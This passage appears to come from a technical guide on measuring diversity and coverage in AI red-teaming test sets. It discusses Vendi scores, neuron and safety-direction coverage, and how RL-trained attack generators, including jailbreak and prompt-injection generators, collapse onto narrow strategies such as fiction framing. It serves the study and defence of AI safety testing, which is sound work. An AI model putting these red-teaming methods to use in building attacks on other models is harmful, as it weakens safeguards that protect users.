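Embeddings are the usual answer to paraphrase. A model converts each test into a list of numbers, eᵢ, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The most common measure built on this, according to Su and colleagues, is the mean pairwise distance:

mean pairwise distance = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs of tests.

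A good embedding would place the waived charge and the cancelled fee close together. But the mean distance between pairs doesn't show how the tests are arranged. Two tight groups far apart can have the same mean distance as one big group surrounded by dozens of unrelated tests.

Another option is to sort the embeddings into clusters and count them. A cluster count is easy to explain, because each cluster is roughly a topic and a person can read a few tests from it. But someone has to decide how similar two tests must be to share a cluster, or how many clusters to look for, and that decision determines the count. The count also ignores how evenly the tests are spread across clusters. Kim and colleagues sorted the test images of a standard image collection into 40 clusters and picked one image from each. By cluster count, those 40 images represented the full test set.

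### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) takes its approach from ecology, where researchers describe a population by its effective number of species. A forest with a hundred species has an effective number close to one if nearly every tree is a pine.

To calculate the score for *N* tests, start with a table *K* that gives the similarity of every test to every other, with 1 for identical tests and 0 for unrelated ones. Divide the table by *N* and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N. These show how the set's variation divides among independent directions. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of *N* species. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

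Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where 0 × ln 0 counts as 0.

The Vendi score of a set of *N* tests runs from 1, when all the tests are identical, to *N*, when all are unrelated. A set with a score of *v* is as diverse as *v* completely dissimilar samples (*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, 2025).

Suppose 100 tests fall into four groups of 25. Tests in the same group are identical, and tests in different groups are unrelated. The table has four square blocks of ones, with zeros everywhere else. After the table is divided by 100, each block contributes one eigenvalue of 25/100 = 0.25, and the other 96 eigenvalues are zero. The entropy is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = ln 4, so the score is 4.

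If the groups instead have 97, 1, 1 and 1 tests, the eigenvalues are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the entropy is 0.0295 + 3 × 0.0461 = 0.168. The score is exp(0.168), or about 1.18. The set still contains four kinds of test, but it is hardly more diverse than a set with only one kind.

The same arithmetic works for other arrangements of 100 tests:

| Arrangement | Number of groups | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
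| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97, 1, 1 and 1 | 4 | 0.06 | 1.18 |
| Two groups of 50 | 2 | 0.51 | 2 |
| One group of 70 and 30 unrelated tests | 31 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| Four groups of 25 | 4 | 0.76 | 4 |
| Twenty groups of 5 | 20 | 0.96 | 20 |
| All 100 unrelated | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |

The mean distance is 0.51 both for a set with two kinds of test and for a set with 31. It also changes little near its maximum. Going from 20 kinds to 100 adds 0.04 to the mean distance but multiplies the Vendi score by five. Friedman and Dieng also note that average dissimilarity becomes less sensitive as diversity grows.

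They also show that the mean distance does not capture correlations between features. For example, the online shop's balanced but incomplete set has 20 short English tests and 20 long Spanish ones. If two tests count as fully similar when they share both language and length, half similar when they share one, and unrelated otherwise, this set has a mean distance of 0.51 and a Vendi score of 2. Spreading the 40 tests evenly over all four combinations of language and length leaves the mean distance at 0.51 but raises the Vendi score to 2.83.

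Testers can choose how heavily to count rare tests. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores, each defined by a number called the order. The standard score has order 1. Order 0 counts every non-zero eigenvalue equally, so the groups of 97, 1, 1 and 1 score 4, while order 2 gives them about 1.06. Low orders are better for checking whether rare kinds are present at all, and high orders for judging whether one kind dominates.

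### What depends on the embedding

All of these results assume that unrelated tests have a similarity of 0. In practice, embeddings of short English requests to the same company will all be somewhat alike. If every pair among 100 different tests has a similarity of 0.3, the Vendi score is about 45 instead of 100. If another embedding model gives every pair of those same tests a similarity of 0.6, the score is about 12. Readers therefore can't use Vendi scores from two papers to tell which test set is more diverse unless both papers used the same embedding model.

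The embedding also determines which differences count. Su and colleagues point out that texts can be embedded by meaning or by style. A good multilingual embedding of meaning places a Polish message next to its English original, so the supplier's translations would add almost nothing to the score. A model that handles Polish badly might put all the Polish messages in a region of their own. Many embedding models also process only a limited amount of text, so two conversations that differ only in the thirtieth turn may get identical embeddings.

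Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They built sequences of datasets, each with 10,000 items, and changed one component of diversity at a time. They changed variety by raising the number of categories from 10 to 50, balance by going from equal categories to very unequal ones, and disparity by spreading 50 categories over more and more unrelated areas. They did this with both artificial points and texts on Wikipedia topics, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance on all three components. The best overall was Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings. Disparity was the hardest component to detect, and detection was harder in real text than in artificial points.

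This is good evidence against using mean distance by default, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement in adversarial testing, where the texts may all be about one narrow subject and differ mainly in tactics.

The same name can refer to different diversity measures. Su and colleagues found that one paper uses "Remote-Clique" for the sum of all pairwise distances and another uses it for their mean. If a tester copies every test once, the sum quadruples, the mean falls slightly and the Vendi score stays the same. Anyone who reports a diversity score should give the formula, the embedding model and the number of tests.

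### Counting only the tests that succeed

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of adversarial inputs developed at Meta and scores it on attack success rate and three other measures. These three look much like the measures of coverage, diversity and representativeness that this subject needs, but two of them count only tests that made the target model fail.

**Coverage** concerns combinations of a policy and a language. With 14 policies and eight languages there are 112 combinations, and

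coverage = (combinations with more than 1,000 unique successes in 10,000 attempts) / (all combinations).

A success is unique if its overlap in word pairs with every earlier success is below one third.

**Diversity** is the number of topics, which they estimate by clustering embeddings of up to 1,000 successful tests for each combination and then averaging.

**Fidelity** measures how closely the tests resemble what real users type. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, on real prompts and used it to calculate perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for the model to predict:

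fidelity = average over policies of (perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of generated tests).

In the basic version of the method, fidelity is 0.475, so the generated tests are roughly twice as hard to predict as real prompts. The ratio concerns the wording of the tests, so it doesn't show whether they include different kinds of request in realistic proportions. A thousand copies of one ordinary request would score very well. The measure also covers only English.

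The coverage measure departs furthest from the ordinary meaning of the word. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues generated 20,000 English tests for each of the 14 policies. They counted a test as successful only if all five sampled answers were unsafe, and a policy as covered if more than 10% of its tests succeeded. With the same tests, coverage was 64.3% (9 of 14 policies) on Meta's Llama 3.1 and 78.6% (11 of 14) on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The difference comes entirely from the target models, and even a very thorough test set would score zero against a model that refused everything.

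Hu and colleagues note that higher coverage can mean a better method or a less safe model. Their topic count has the same ambiguity. When they trained a target model over two rounds to refuse earlier attacks and ran the same basic method against it, the average success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7% and the number of topics from 196.1 to 165.3. The generator had not become narrower. Fewer tests succeeded, so some policies may have had fewer than 1,000 successes left to cluster, and smaller samples tend to contain fewer topics. They also write that the diversity score is the same for all the models they compare because the tests are the same, but this doesn't fit their own definition.

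The supplier could mistake a narrow set of successes, the tests that made the assistant fail, for a narrow test set. Suppose a generator writes 200 varied tests for each of the five request types and the assistant fails only on backdated tariffs. Any diversity score calculated on the successes will be low because they all concern one request type, even though the test set was broad and the assistant has one weakness. It is better to calculate diversity both over all the tests, to judge the test set, and over the successes, to see how widely the assistant fails.

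Improving one of the three measures can also worsen another, which a single combined score would not show. When Hu and colleagues told the generator to avoid the topic of an earlier success, topics rose from 196.1 to 225.3 but coverage fell from 64.3% to 57.1%. Steering the wording towards real prompts raised fidelity to 0.498 but lowered coverage to 57.1% and topics to 175.9.

### Counting neurons

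Text measures can't show whether two different-looking tests have different effects on the target model. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage inside the model, by analogy with ordinary software testing, where a tool records which lines of a program the tests have run. The testing tool DeepXplore introduced the idea for neural networks in 2017. A neuron produces a number for each input, and testers count it as activated if the number exceeds a threshold *t*:

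neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed *t* on at least one test) / (all neurons).

Later versions of neuron coverage measure neurons' outputs in more detail. One divides the range of each neuron's outputs in training into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another counts only outputs outside that range. Neural Coverage (NLC) uses no thresholds and adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary together.

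Most of the early evidence came from image recognition and was discouraging. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage could make inputs less natural and even coincide with worse fault detection, while other studies found that higher coverage didn't reliably correspond to a better model. Kim and colleagues then examined the coverage measure NLC, one version of which ignores any test that would lower the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. When they shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total, although the measure was supposed to reflect every layer.

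The size of language models also makes coverage hard to measure. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 queries. That rules out coverage criteria that need each neuron's range over all the training data, and only five of the criteria they reviewed were practical. In their experiments with a Llama 2 chat model, 200 ordinary queries and their paraphrases stayed in the same cluster from the early layers to the last. The internal states therefore reflect meaning, but it is still unclear whether counting neurons is a good way to extract it.

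*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest test so far, with seven criteria and models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. The models are old and small by current standards, but the study's controls are good. To find out whether coverage responds to errors, the researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added slightly altered texts that the model either got wrong or still got right. Both additions raised most coverage scores, but the texts that caused errors raised them by only 0.32% more, so nearly all the gain came from adding new texts of any kind.

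Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with sets made by slightly altering a few of them. The coverage criteria ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on text generation. Sets with two classes also scored higher than sets with one in 30 of 33 comparisons. Many of the misses occurred because the score had already reached its maximum. With a low threshold, for example, BERT's neuron coverage was 100% on both the varied texts and the near-copies.

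Kim and colleagues had already objected to the design of that first comparison, which earlier researchers had used on images. A network may respond quite differently to noisy copies of the same picture, and 100 well-chosen pictures can keep most of the diversity of 10,000. The "expected order" is therefore partly an assumption. Even if it is correct, an ordinary embedding, which needs no access to the target model, would very likely also separate 5,000 different texts from 5,000 near-copies.

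Using coverage to guide how new tests were generated helped a little. Ren and colleagues report a 4.56% increase in error-causing texts in their paper's abstract, but 3.35% in its introduction.

### Directions related to safety

One explanation for these weak results is that neuron coverage treats all neurons alike, although most of a language model's computation is unrelated to safety. In *RACC* (February 2026), Wei, Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring only the safety-related computation.

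They begin with a calibration set of 100 harmful requests, spread evenly over the categories of interest, and record the target model's activations in its middle layers. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these activations vary most, and they keep 64. Each test *x* gets a value for each direction *j*:

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where vⱼ is the direction, h(x) is the model's activation for the test and μ is the average over the calibration set. The simplest of their six criteria is the share of directions in which at least one test exceeds a threshold. Another counts pairs of directions that exceed a threshold in the same test, which is pairwise coverage with directions in place of listed features. The others count directions that are among a test's two strongest, bands of intensity, clusters of calibration requests that the tests reach, and clusters with a test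 unusually far from the centre.

Wei and colleagues compared RACC with the five practical neuron criteria on three models of about seven billion parameters. They started with a set of harmful requests and added different kinds of test. The table gives the average change in score, first with requests from SORRY-Bench and then with those from ORBench-Toxic, a larger benchmark with ten harm categories.

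| Added tests | Neuron criteria | RACC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More harmful requests | +8.8%, +7.9% | +5.8%, +11.0% |
| Rephrasings of existing requests | +7.8%, +21.7% | +1.7%, +6.7% |
| Harmless instructions | +21.6%, +43.3% | +0.8%, +2.7% |
| Requests that succeeded | +9.6%, +12.9% | +7.7%, +17.9% |

Filling a safety test set with harmless instructions improves its scores on the neuron criteria the most. Harmless instructions do differ from harmful ones, but this isn't the difference a safety tester wants. The averages also hide differences between the criteria. The original neuron coverage was already about 99% or higher, so it barely changed, and the large rises came mostly from criteria that track which neurons are the most active.

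RACC's scores also rose with variety. With the number of tests fixed at 100, going from two harm categories to ten raised its average score by 52%, while the average neuron coverage score rose by 1%. In a sorting task, half of the candidate tests were rephrasings and harmless instructions. When the researchers used RACC's combined score to select half of the SORRY-Bench pool, they kept 70% of the useful tests. With neuron coverage they kept 25%, half of what random selection would be expected to keep.

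The calibration set is RACC's version of the feature list and has the same weakness. When Wei and colleagues calibrated on two harm categories and tested on two others, the score was 25% lower than when the categories matched. This drop is deliberate, but it means tests of a harm missing from the calibration set will tend to look less valuable than they are. The 64 directions also have no names, so a supplier can learn from a low score that something is missing, but not what tests to write.

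Coverage also depends on the thresholds. With the same settings, starting sets from SORRY-Bench covered 99% of the directions in Qwen 2.5 and 49% in Llama 2. The Qwen score had almost no room to rise, and comparing the two models' scores would be meaningless. Wei and colleagues offer a way to derive the thresholds from the calibration set instead.

A deeper disagreement is over whether successful attacks should raise a test set's score. Wei and colleagues require a good criterion to score a set higher when it includes more requests that make the model fail. That conflicts with the distinction Kim and colleagues draw between covering a lot and exposing faults. The distinction is worth keeping when judging a test set, because tests that used to exploit a weakness still cover it after a developer fixes it. RACC makes more sense for deciding which of many candidate attacks to run first.

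### Which measure to use

The choice depends on the question and on what the tester has access to.

| Question | Measure | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the set contain near-copies? | Distinct n-grams or self-BLEU | Texts only; equal numbers and lengths |
| How many really different tests does it amount to? | Vendi score over all tests | One embedding model for every set compared |
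| What topics does it contain? | Clusters, with a person reading samples | An embedding and a choice of cluster size |
| Which listed situations are missing? | Feature and pairwise coverage | A feature list and labels |
| For how many policies can this generator make this model fail? | Hu and colleagues' coverage | Test results and a fixed number of attempts |
| Does the wording resemble users' wording? | Fidelity | A sample of real prompts |
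| Which candidate attacks should run first? | RACC | The model's internal activations and a calibration set |

For most test sets, the Vendi score and the feature counts are the most useful pair, because each detects a failure that the other misses. If a set contained fifty copies of a message in each of the supplier's scenarios, the feature counts would show full coverage, but the Vendi score would reveal the repetition. The feature counts would reveal the missing coverage in a set like the shop's varied Spanish conversations. The supplier can calculate both before sending any messages to the assistant, so the results can't depend on how safe the assistant is.

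Neuron coverage isn't in the table because it needs full access to the model, hardly distinguishes errors from noise, and has its best results on a task that measures that need less compute can probably do.

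## Why generators write similar tests

A language model writes a test one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token at random according to its probability. If the same few choices are very likely at every step, the tests come out alike. The probabilities are uneven from the start, and seeds, templates and training usually make them more uneven. Testers can also narrow a varied set afterwards by discarding most of it.

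### A preference for typical answers

Perez and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model learns biases from its training text, so the tests it generates are biased towards some topics and groups of people. Their prompt asked only for a list of questions to ask someone. The most common phrases in the results concerned work, school, family, romance and hobbies, because these are sensible things to ask someone about.

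Their remedy was to generate many more messages. Suppose the energy supplier's generator mentions disconnection in one message out of 10,000. A set of 1,000 messages has about a 10% chance of including the subject at all, but a set of 500,000 would include it about 50 times.

Generating more tests can't produce the ones that the sampling rule excludes. Perez and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose the supplier does the same, and 97% of the probability for a message's first word goes to common English words and 3% to much less likely Welsh ones. The rule discards all the Welsh words, so the generator will never begin a message in Welsh, however many messages it writes. A looser rule would allow Welsh words but also produce more garbled text.

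A more capable generator isn't necessarily more varied. Given the same prompt, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters wrote questions with a self-BLEU of 42.3, compared with 32.5 for its 7-billion-parameter version (a higher score means more repetition). This is one comparison between old models, and neither had received the later training on human ratings that chat assistants get. Tava cites research that found that this kind of training also reduced diversity, so a tester who uses a chat assistant as the generator may start with a narrower range of tests. Adding a second assistant increases variety only to the extent that its tendencies differ from the first one's, and models trained on much the same text probably share many of them.

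### Copies of a seed

Templates produce many messages that test the same scenario. If the supplier writes one request for a waived charge and fills in 40 names and 25 amounts, it has 1,000 messages but only one scenario. Asking a model for variations on a seed message gives more natural results, but nothing prompts the model to change the language, request type or length unless the instruction mentions them.

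Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, measured how much a seed constrains a search for prompt injections. Their tool can either keep reworking a seed attack or try to write attacks with each of 34 techniques from a published list. They ran both methods against an Alibaba model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, with up to 529 attempts per task.

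| Result | Reworking the seed | Going through the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with a successful attack | 67.0% | 42.9% |
| Techniques that had succeeded by attempt 100 | 20 | 24 |
| Techniques that had succeeded by attempt 529 | 20 | 31 |

Of the successes from reworking the seed, 99% kept one of the seed's techniques, and the last 429 attempts added no new techniques. A tester who looked only at the success rate would still strongly prefer this method.

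The comparison of techniques somewhat favours the list method, because the same list is used to instruct that method and to measure both, but this doesn't explain why the reworked attacks stayed so close to their seed. Reworking's advantage in success also depended on having a good seed. On another benchmark, with 41 scenarios, the same seed never worked unchanged. Reworking it succeeded in 12 scenarios, and going through the list in 14.

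Examples in a prompt also act as seeds. Damianakis and Psounis report that in PIMiner, a rival tool, two of seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples that the generator sees. But examples don't always make the wording more repetitive. For each prompt, Perez and colleagues drew a new set of five examples from a pool of half a million earlier questions. They selected each question with probability proportional to exp(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive and *T* is a setting called the temperature. A question with *r* = 0.9 is 2.7 times as likely to be selected as one with *r* = 0.8 when *T* = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when *T* = 0.01.

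With their smaller generator and *T* = 0.001, the share of offensive replies rose from 4.3% without examples to 13.4% with them. Self-BLEU rose only from 32.5 to 33.7, suggesting little loss of diversity. However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%. Self-BLEU couldn't detect this shift from innocent to provocative questions because it measures shared wording.

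### Rewards for success alone

Suppose the supplier's generator writes equal numbers of the five request types. The assistant gives in to 10% of requests for a backdated tariff and 5% of requests of every other type. The supplier keeps the messages that succeed, trains the generator to imitate them, and repeats the process. If the imitation is perfect, each type's share changes as follows:

new share = old share × (success rate of that type / average success rate).

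For the Vendi score in the table, messages of the same type count as identical and messages of different types as unrelated.

| Rounds of training | Share of backdated tariffs | Average success rate | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 6.0% | 5.00 |
| 1 | 33% | 6.7% | 4.76 |
| 2 | 50% | 7.5% | 4.00 |
| 3 | 67% | 8.3% | 3.00 |
| 5 | 89% | 9.4% | 1.65 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 10.0% | 1.03 |

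After ten rounds, a set of 1,000 messages would contain about one message of each of the other types. The last five of those rounds would add only about half a percentage point to the success rate but remove nearly all the remaining variety. A smaller advantage would delay this loss of variety but not prevent it. If backdated tariffs succeeded 6% of the time instead of 10%, they would make up 61% of the messages after ten rounds and 91% after twenty.

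Reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction. If the reward is success and nothing else, no strategy beats writing the single most successful message every time. Developers therefore often add a penalty for drifting away from the generator's original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible shares are proportional to

starting share × exp(success rate / β).

In the supplier's case, backdated tariffs would make up 40% of the messages at β = 0.05 and 97% at β = 0.01. Because of the exponential, a modest change in the penalty can determine whether a generator stays varied or collapses.

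Perez and colleagues' results show such a jump. Their table of results for the larger generator gives these figures:

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Share of three-word runs that are unique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt alone | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Prompt with successful examples | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Training on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
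| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Weakening the reinforcement learning penalty from strong to medium doubled the success rate and almost halved the share of unique three-word runs. The six generated sets rank in the same order on all four diversity measures, and each set has the same number of questions, so size doesn't distort the comparison. The strong-penalty generator was nearly as varied as the one it started from, which had been trained on successful questions, so much of its loss of diversity came before reinforcement learning began.

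Success and diversity can sometimes increase together. *No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment with much smaller models. Its most successful generator drew offensive replies 68.9% of the time and was also the most repetitive, with a self-BLEU of 59.5. Prompting alone drew offensive replies 1.7% of the time, with a self-BLEU of 37.0. But reinforcement learning made another generator both slightly more successful (3.7% to 4.2%) and less repetitive (45.0 to 38.8).

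Many recent generators learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attacks that pursue the same goal. Each attack gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

The advantage formula doesn't favour new ways of succeeding over old ones. If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and that of each failure is −0.26, so training strongly reinforces whatever worked first. If three near-copies and one different attack succeed, all four get the same advantage, so training reinforces the copied pattern three times as much in total as the different one. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, whether the attacks are identical or completely different.

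### Tava's three training runs

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained generators and target models against each other at Microsoft using GRPO, and found that the generator's diversity tended to collapse. They also rewarded the generator for coherent attacks that followed the assigned goal and strategy, but this evidently wasn't enough to preserve diversity. Two recent techniques meant to counter this kind of collapse didn't fix it either.

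Tava, also at Microsoft, tried to reproduce the narrowing by rewarding the generator only for successful attacks. The generator was a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the target was Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. In each round, the generator was updated twice and the target once. Before each of its updates, the generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, and a classifier judged which attacks succeeded. The penalty for drifting from the original generator was weak. Tava ran the experiment three times with different random seeds, for 12 rounds each.

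To measure diversity, Tava had the generator write eight attacks for each of 26 other behaviours and computed Attack Diversity Retention (ADR):

ADR = (sum over behaviours of the mean distance between the trained generator's attacks) / (the same sum for the untrained generator).

The distances are cosine distances between embeddings. A value of 1 means the generator's attacks on each behaviour are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of the spread. The calculation uses 25 of the 26 behaviours, because the untrained generator wrote fewer than two valid attacks for the other one. It includes both failed and successful attacks, so a low value reflects the generator and not just the target's weaknesses.

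Before training began, Tava set two conditions for calling diversity reduced: ADR and its whole 95% interval had to be below 0.75, and the generator had to have become clearly more successful. Success meant that the first attack on a behaviour worked against the original, untrained target, so the target's own training didn't affect the comparison.

| Result | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
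| ADR after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 12 rounds (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| Final ADR adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Behaviours where the first attack worked, out of 26 | 1 → 22 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 20 |
| Increase in success rate | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

All three runs first met the criterion after 12 rounds. Diversity rose in two of them before it fell. In run 1, ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second update, while run 3 started at about 1 and then declined. A generator that rarely succeeds may have to move away from the tests it usually writes before it finds a new kind to repeat, though Tava didn't test this explanation. A developer who measured diversity only after the first few updates would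 have concluded that training was making two of the generators more varied. After four rounds, run 1's success rate had risen from 4% to 42% with no loss of diversity.

The end point is less certain than the intervals suggest. Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, but decided to do so after seeing that the intervals in all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22. ADR also fluctuates. In run 1, it went back up from 0.66 at update 16 to 0.83 at update 18. Stopping at a low point may make the decline look larger and more settled than it is. Tava drew fresh attacks for the final checks, but from the same generators and behaviours, and 47% to 74% of the texts matched those from the preceding measurement.

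Some of the decline comes from attacks getting longer. By the end, attacks were 1.16 to 2.07 times as long as at the start, and even the untrained generator's longer attacks were closer together in the embedding than its short ones. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.68 to 0.72, with intervals that extended past 0.75 but stayed below 1. The evidence for a loss of diversity is therefore strong for these models and behaviours, but the loss may be closer to 30% than to the 37% to 39% that the main measure gives.

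Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families of strategy. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. At the final update they made up 79% of successes in run 1 and 63% in run 2, but only 32% in run 3, where three other families each had between 17% and 30%. The runs had nearly the same ADR, so ADR alone isn't enough to tell whether a generator has settled on one strategy or writes closer variants of several. The family labels are approximate, since software assigned each attack to the nearest description and no person checked the results.

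These generators would also appear to have good coverage in a report that listed only harmful behaviours, because the test procedure gives them each of the 26 behaviours to attack in turn. But their attacks on each behaviour become less varied.

Tava trained every run in the same way, with no comparison arm in which the generator also earned a reward for diversity and none in which the target stayed fixed. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the loss a diversity reward would have prevented, or whether training the target at the same time made the loss worse.

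### Single patterns in longer conversations

Conversations give a generator more room to vary, but training it to succeed can narrow those conversations too. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, compares three ways to generate tests. Static methods don't use the target model, offline methods learn from existing conversations with it, and online methods learn from its replies to the tests they write. In one task, the target first answers a factual question correctly, and the test succeeds if a challenge from the user makes it say it was wrong.

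The online generators were far more successful. Against Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the online generator that wrote a single message succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the offline method. But Huang and colleagues found that online generators tended to converge on one pattern. In this task, the generator had the user interrupt, attribute an answer to the model and say the answer was wrong. In a task about harmful requests, it kept asking for an article in favour of something harmful. The offline method's tests were usually more varied.

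Repetition also occurred within conversations. In a simple version of the method, the generator wrote the same message at every turn and the target repeated its reply, so the researchers added a penalty for overlap between consecutive messages. They also had the generator choose a general strategy before writing each message. This raised the success rate in one experiment from about 40% to nearly 80%, but the generators still converged.

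The reward may not fully explain the convergence, since Huang and colleagues used no penalty for drifting from the original generator. They also judged variety by reading the tests and did not report a diversity score like Tava's. Generators trained on different single examples settled on different patterns, although some of these patterns rarely worked on the full set of tests. The pattern a generator settles on evidently depends on the example it was trained on, so several separately trained generators can cover more patterns than one generator can.

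### Keeping the tests that beat one model

A varied generator can still produce a narrow test set if testers keep only the messages that succeed. Suppose the supplier writes 200 messages for each of five request types, and Assistant A gives in to 30% of requests for a backdated tariff and 1% of all other requests. If the supplier keeps only the successful messages, it will have on average 60 about backdated tariffs and 2 of each other type. Backdated tariffs then make up 88% of the set, up from 20%.

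The supplier then uses the 68 messages that A failed to test assistant B, which gives in to 30% of requests for a price guarantee and 1% of everything else. On the original 1,000 messages, A and B would have the same failure rate, 6.8%. On these 68, B's expected failure rate is only 1.9%, assuming that messages that fooled A are no more likely to fool B than others of the same type. B looks much safer than A because the supplier kept only the messages that A failed.

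Benchmarks similarly become worse at exposing failures as they age. Huang and colleagues ran a fixed set of conversations from early 2024 on newer models. These conversations exposed no failures in Llama 3.1 or the two smaller Qwen3 models they tested, while their online generators made the same models fail in 35% to 52% of tests.

Training against a single target builds this selection into the generator. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments for GPT-Red, a generator that trained alongside one target often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. When only the generator learned, it did well mainly against the target it had trained on and was more likely to collapse. OpenAI gives no figures for these comparisons.

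A generator can easily settle on an attack that works well against every target. OpenAI discouraged this by using many targets, including some that were very robust to different types of attack, so that the generator had to look for each one's weaknesses. In one demonstration with nine fixed targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but attacks can be specific to a target and still resemble one another. OpenAI judged how varied the finished generator's attacks were by inspecting them.

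### The two-template result

Developers also use generated attacks to train target models, so a narrow set could leave a model with narrow defences. Damianakis and Psounis cite a model that became more vulnerable to an unseen family of attacks after training on generated attacks that clustered on two templates. The success rate of the unseen attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The result comes from a pilot experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with a collection of fixed prompt injections and added attacks from a generator trained by reinforcement learning. The generator was rewarded when an attack worked and the agent also completed the user's real task. The added attacks mostly followed two templates. The researchers then trained a small Qwen3 model on safe responses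 to the whole collection. The 25.7% and 30.7% figures are correct, but the paper's other results are more mixed.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success of the one unseen family | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Average success of unseen fixed attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Success of attacks that adapt to the model | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User's task completed despite an attack | 44.5% | 40.8% |
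| User's task completed with no attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

On average, the training made the model more resistant to unseen attacks, though it made one family of attacks more successful. He et al. write that the training failed to improve robustness against unseen strategies, which fits that family's result but not their own average. That family's success rate rose by five percentage points in a single pilot, so chance may explain some of the rise.

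The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two templates either. The "before" figures come from the model without any adversarial training, so the changes reflect the fixed and generated attacks together. Measuring the effect of clustering would have required another model trained on the same number of attacks, but of more varied kinds.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues divided a generator's training into five phases and used the attacks from each phase to train a fresh copy of the target. They also scored how well strategies from the pilot explained each phase's attacks. With no reward for diversity, this score rose from 0.797 to 0.860, so the generator's attacks stayed close to the pilot strategies. The success rate of another unseen attack family against the fresh targets rose from 20% to 25%. When the generator was also rewarded for new strategies, the score fell from 0.777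 to 0.659 and the unseen family's success rate fell from 50% to 20%. However, the two runs started from very different success rates and ended only five points apart.

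## Generating tests from a list of features

A generator that picks its own subjects tends to keep picking the same ones. Testers can take that choice away by deciding on the feature values themselves and asking the generator only for a message that fits them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the combinations of feature values to test.
2. Write each combination into the generator's instructions.
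3. Generate several candidate tests for each combination.
4. Label the candidates independently of what the instructions requested.
5. Generate more candidates for the combinations that are still empty.

### From a plan to a test

An ordinary program should choose the combinations, because language models are bad at producing values in set proportions. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that five models systematically failed when they had to write 1,000 samples matching stated distributions of attributes such as gender and height. The energy supplier can use its pairwise grid of 20 tests. The first rows are shown below, and the last column shows how many of the 113 pairs of values have appeared so far.

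| Test | Request type | Language | Situation | Turns | Channel | Pairs covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Waived charge | English | No bill yet | 1 | Chat | 10 |
| 2 | Waived charge | Welsh | Paid up | 2–5 | Phone | 20 |
| 3 | Waived charge | Polish | Behind | 6+ | Chat | 29 |
| 4 | Waived charge | Urdu | No bill yet | 1 | Phone | 35 |
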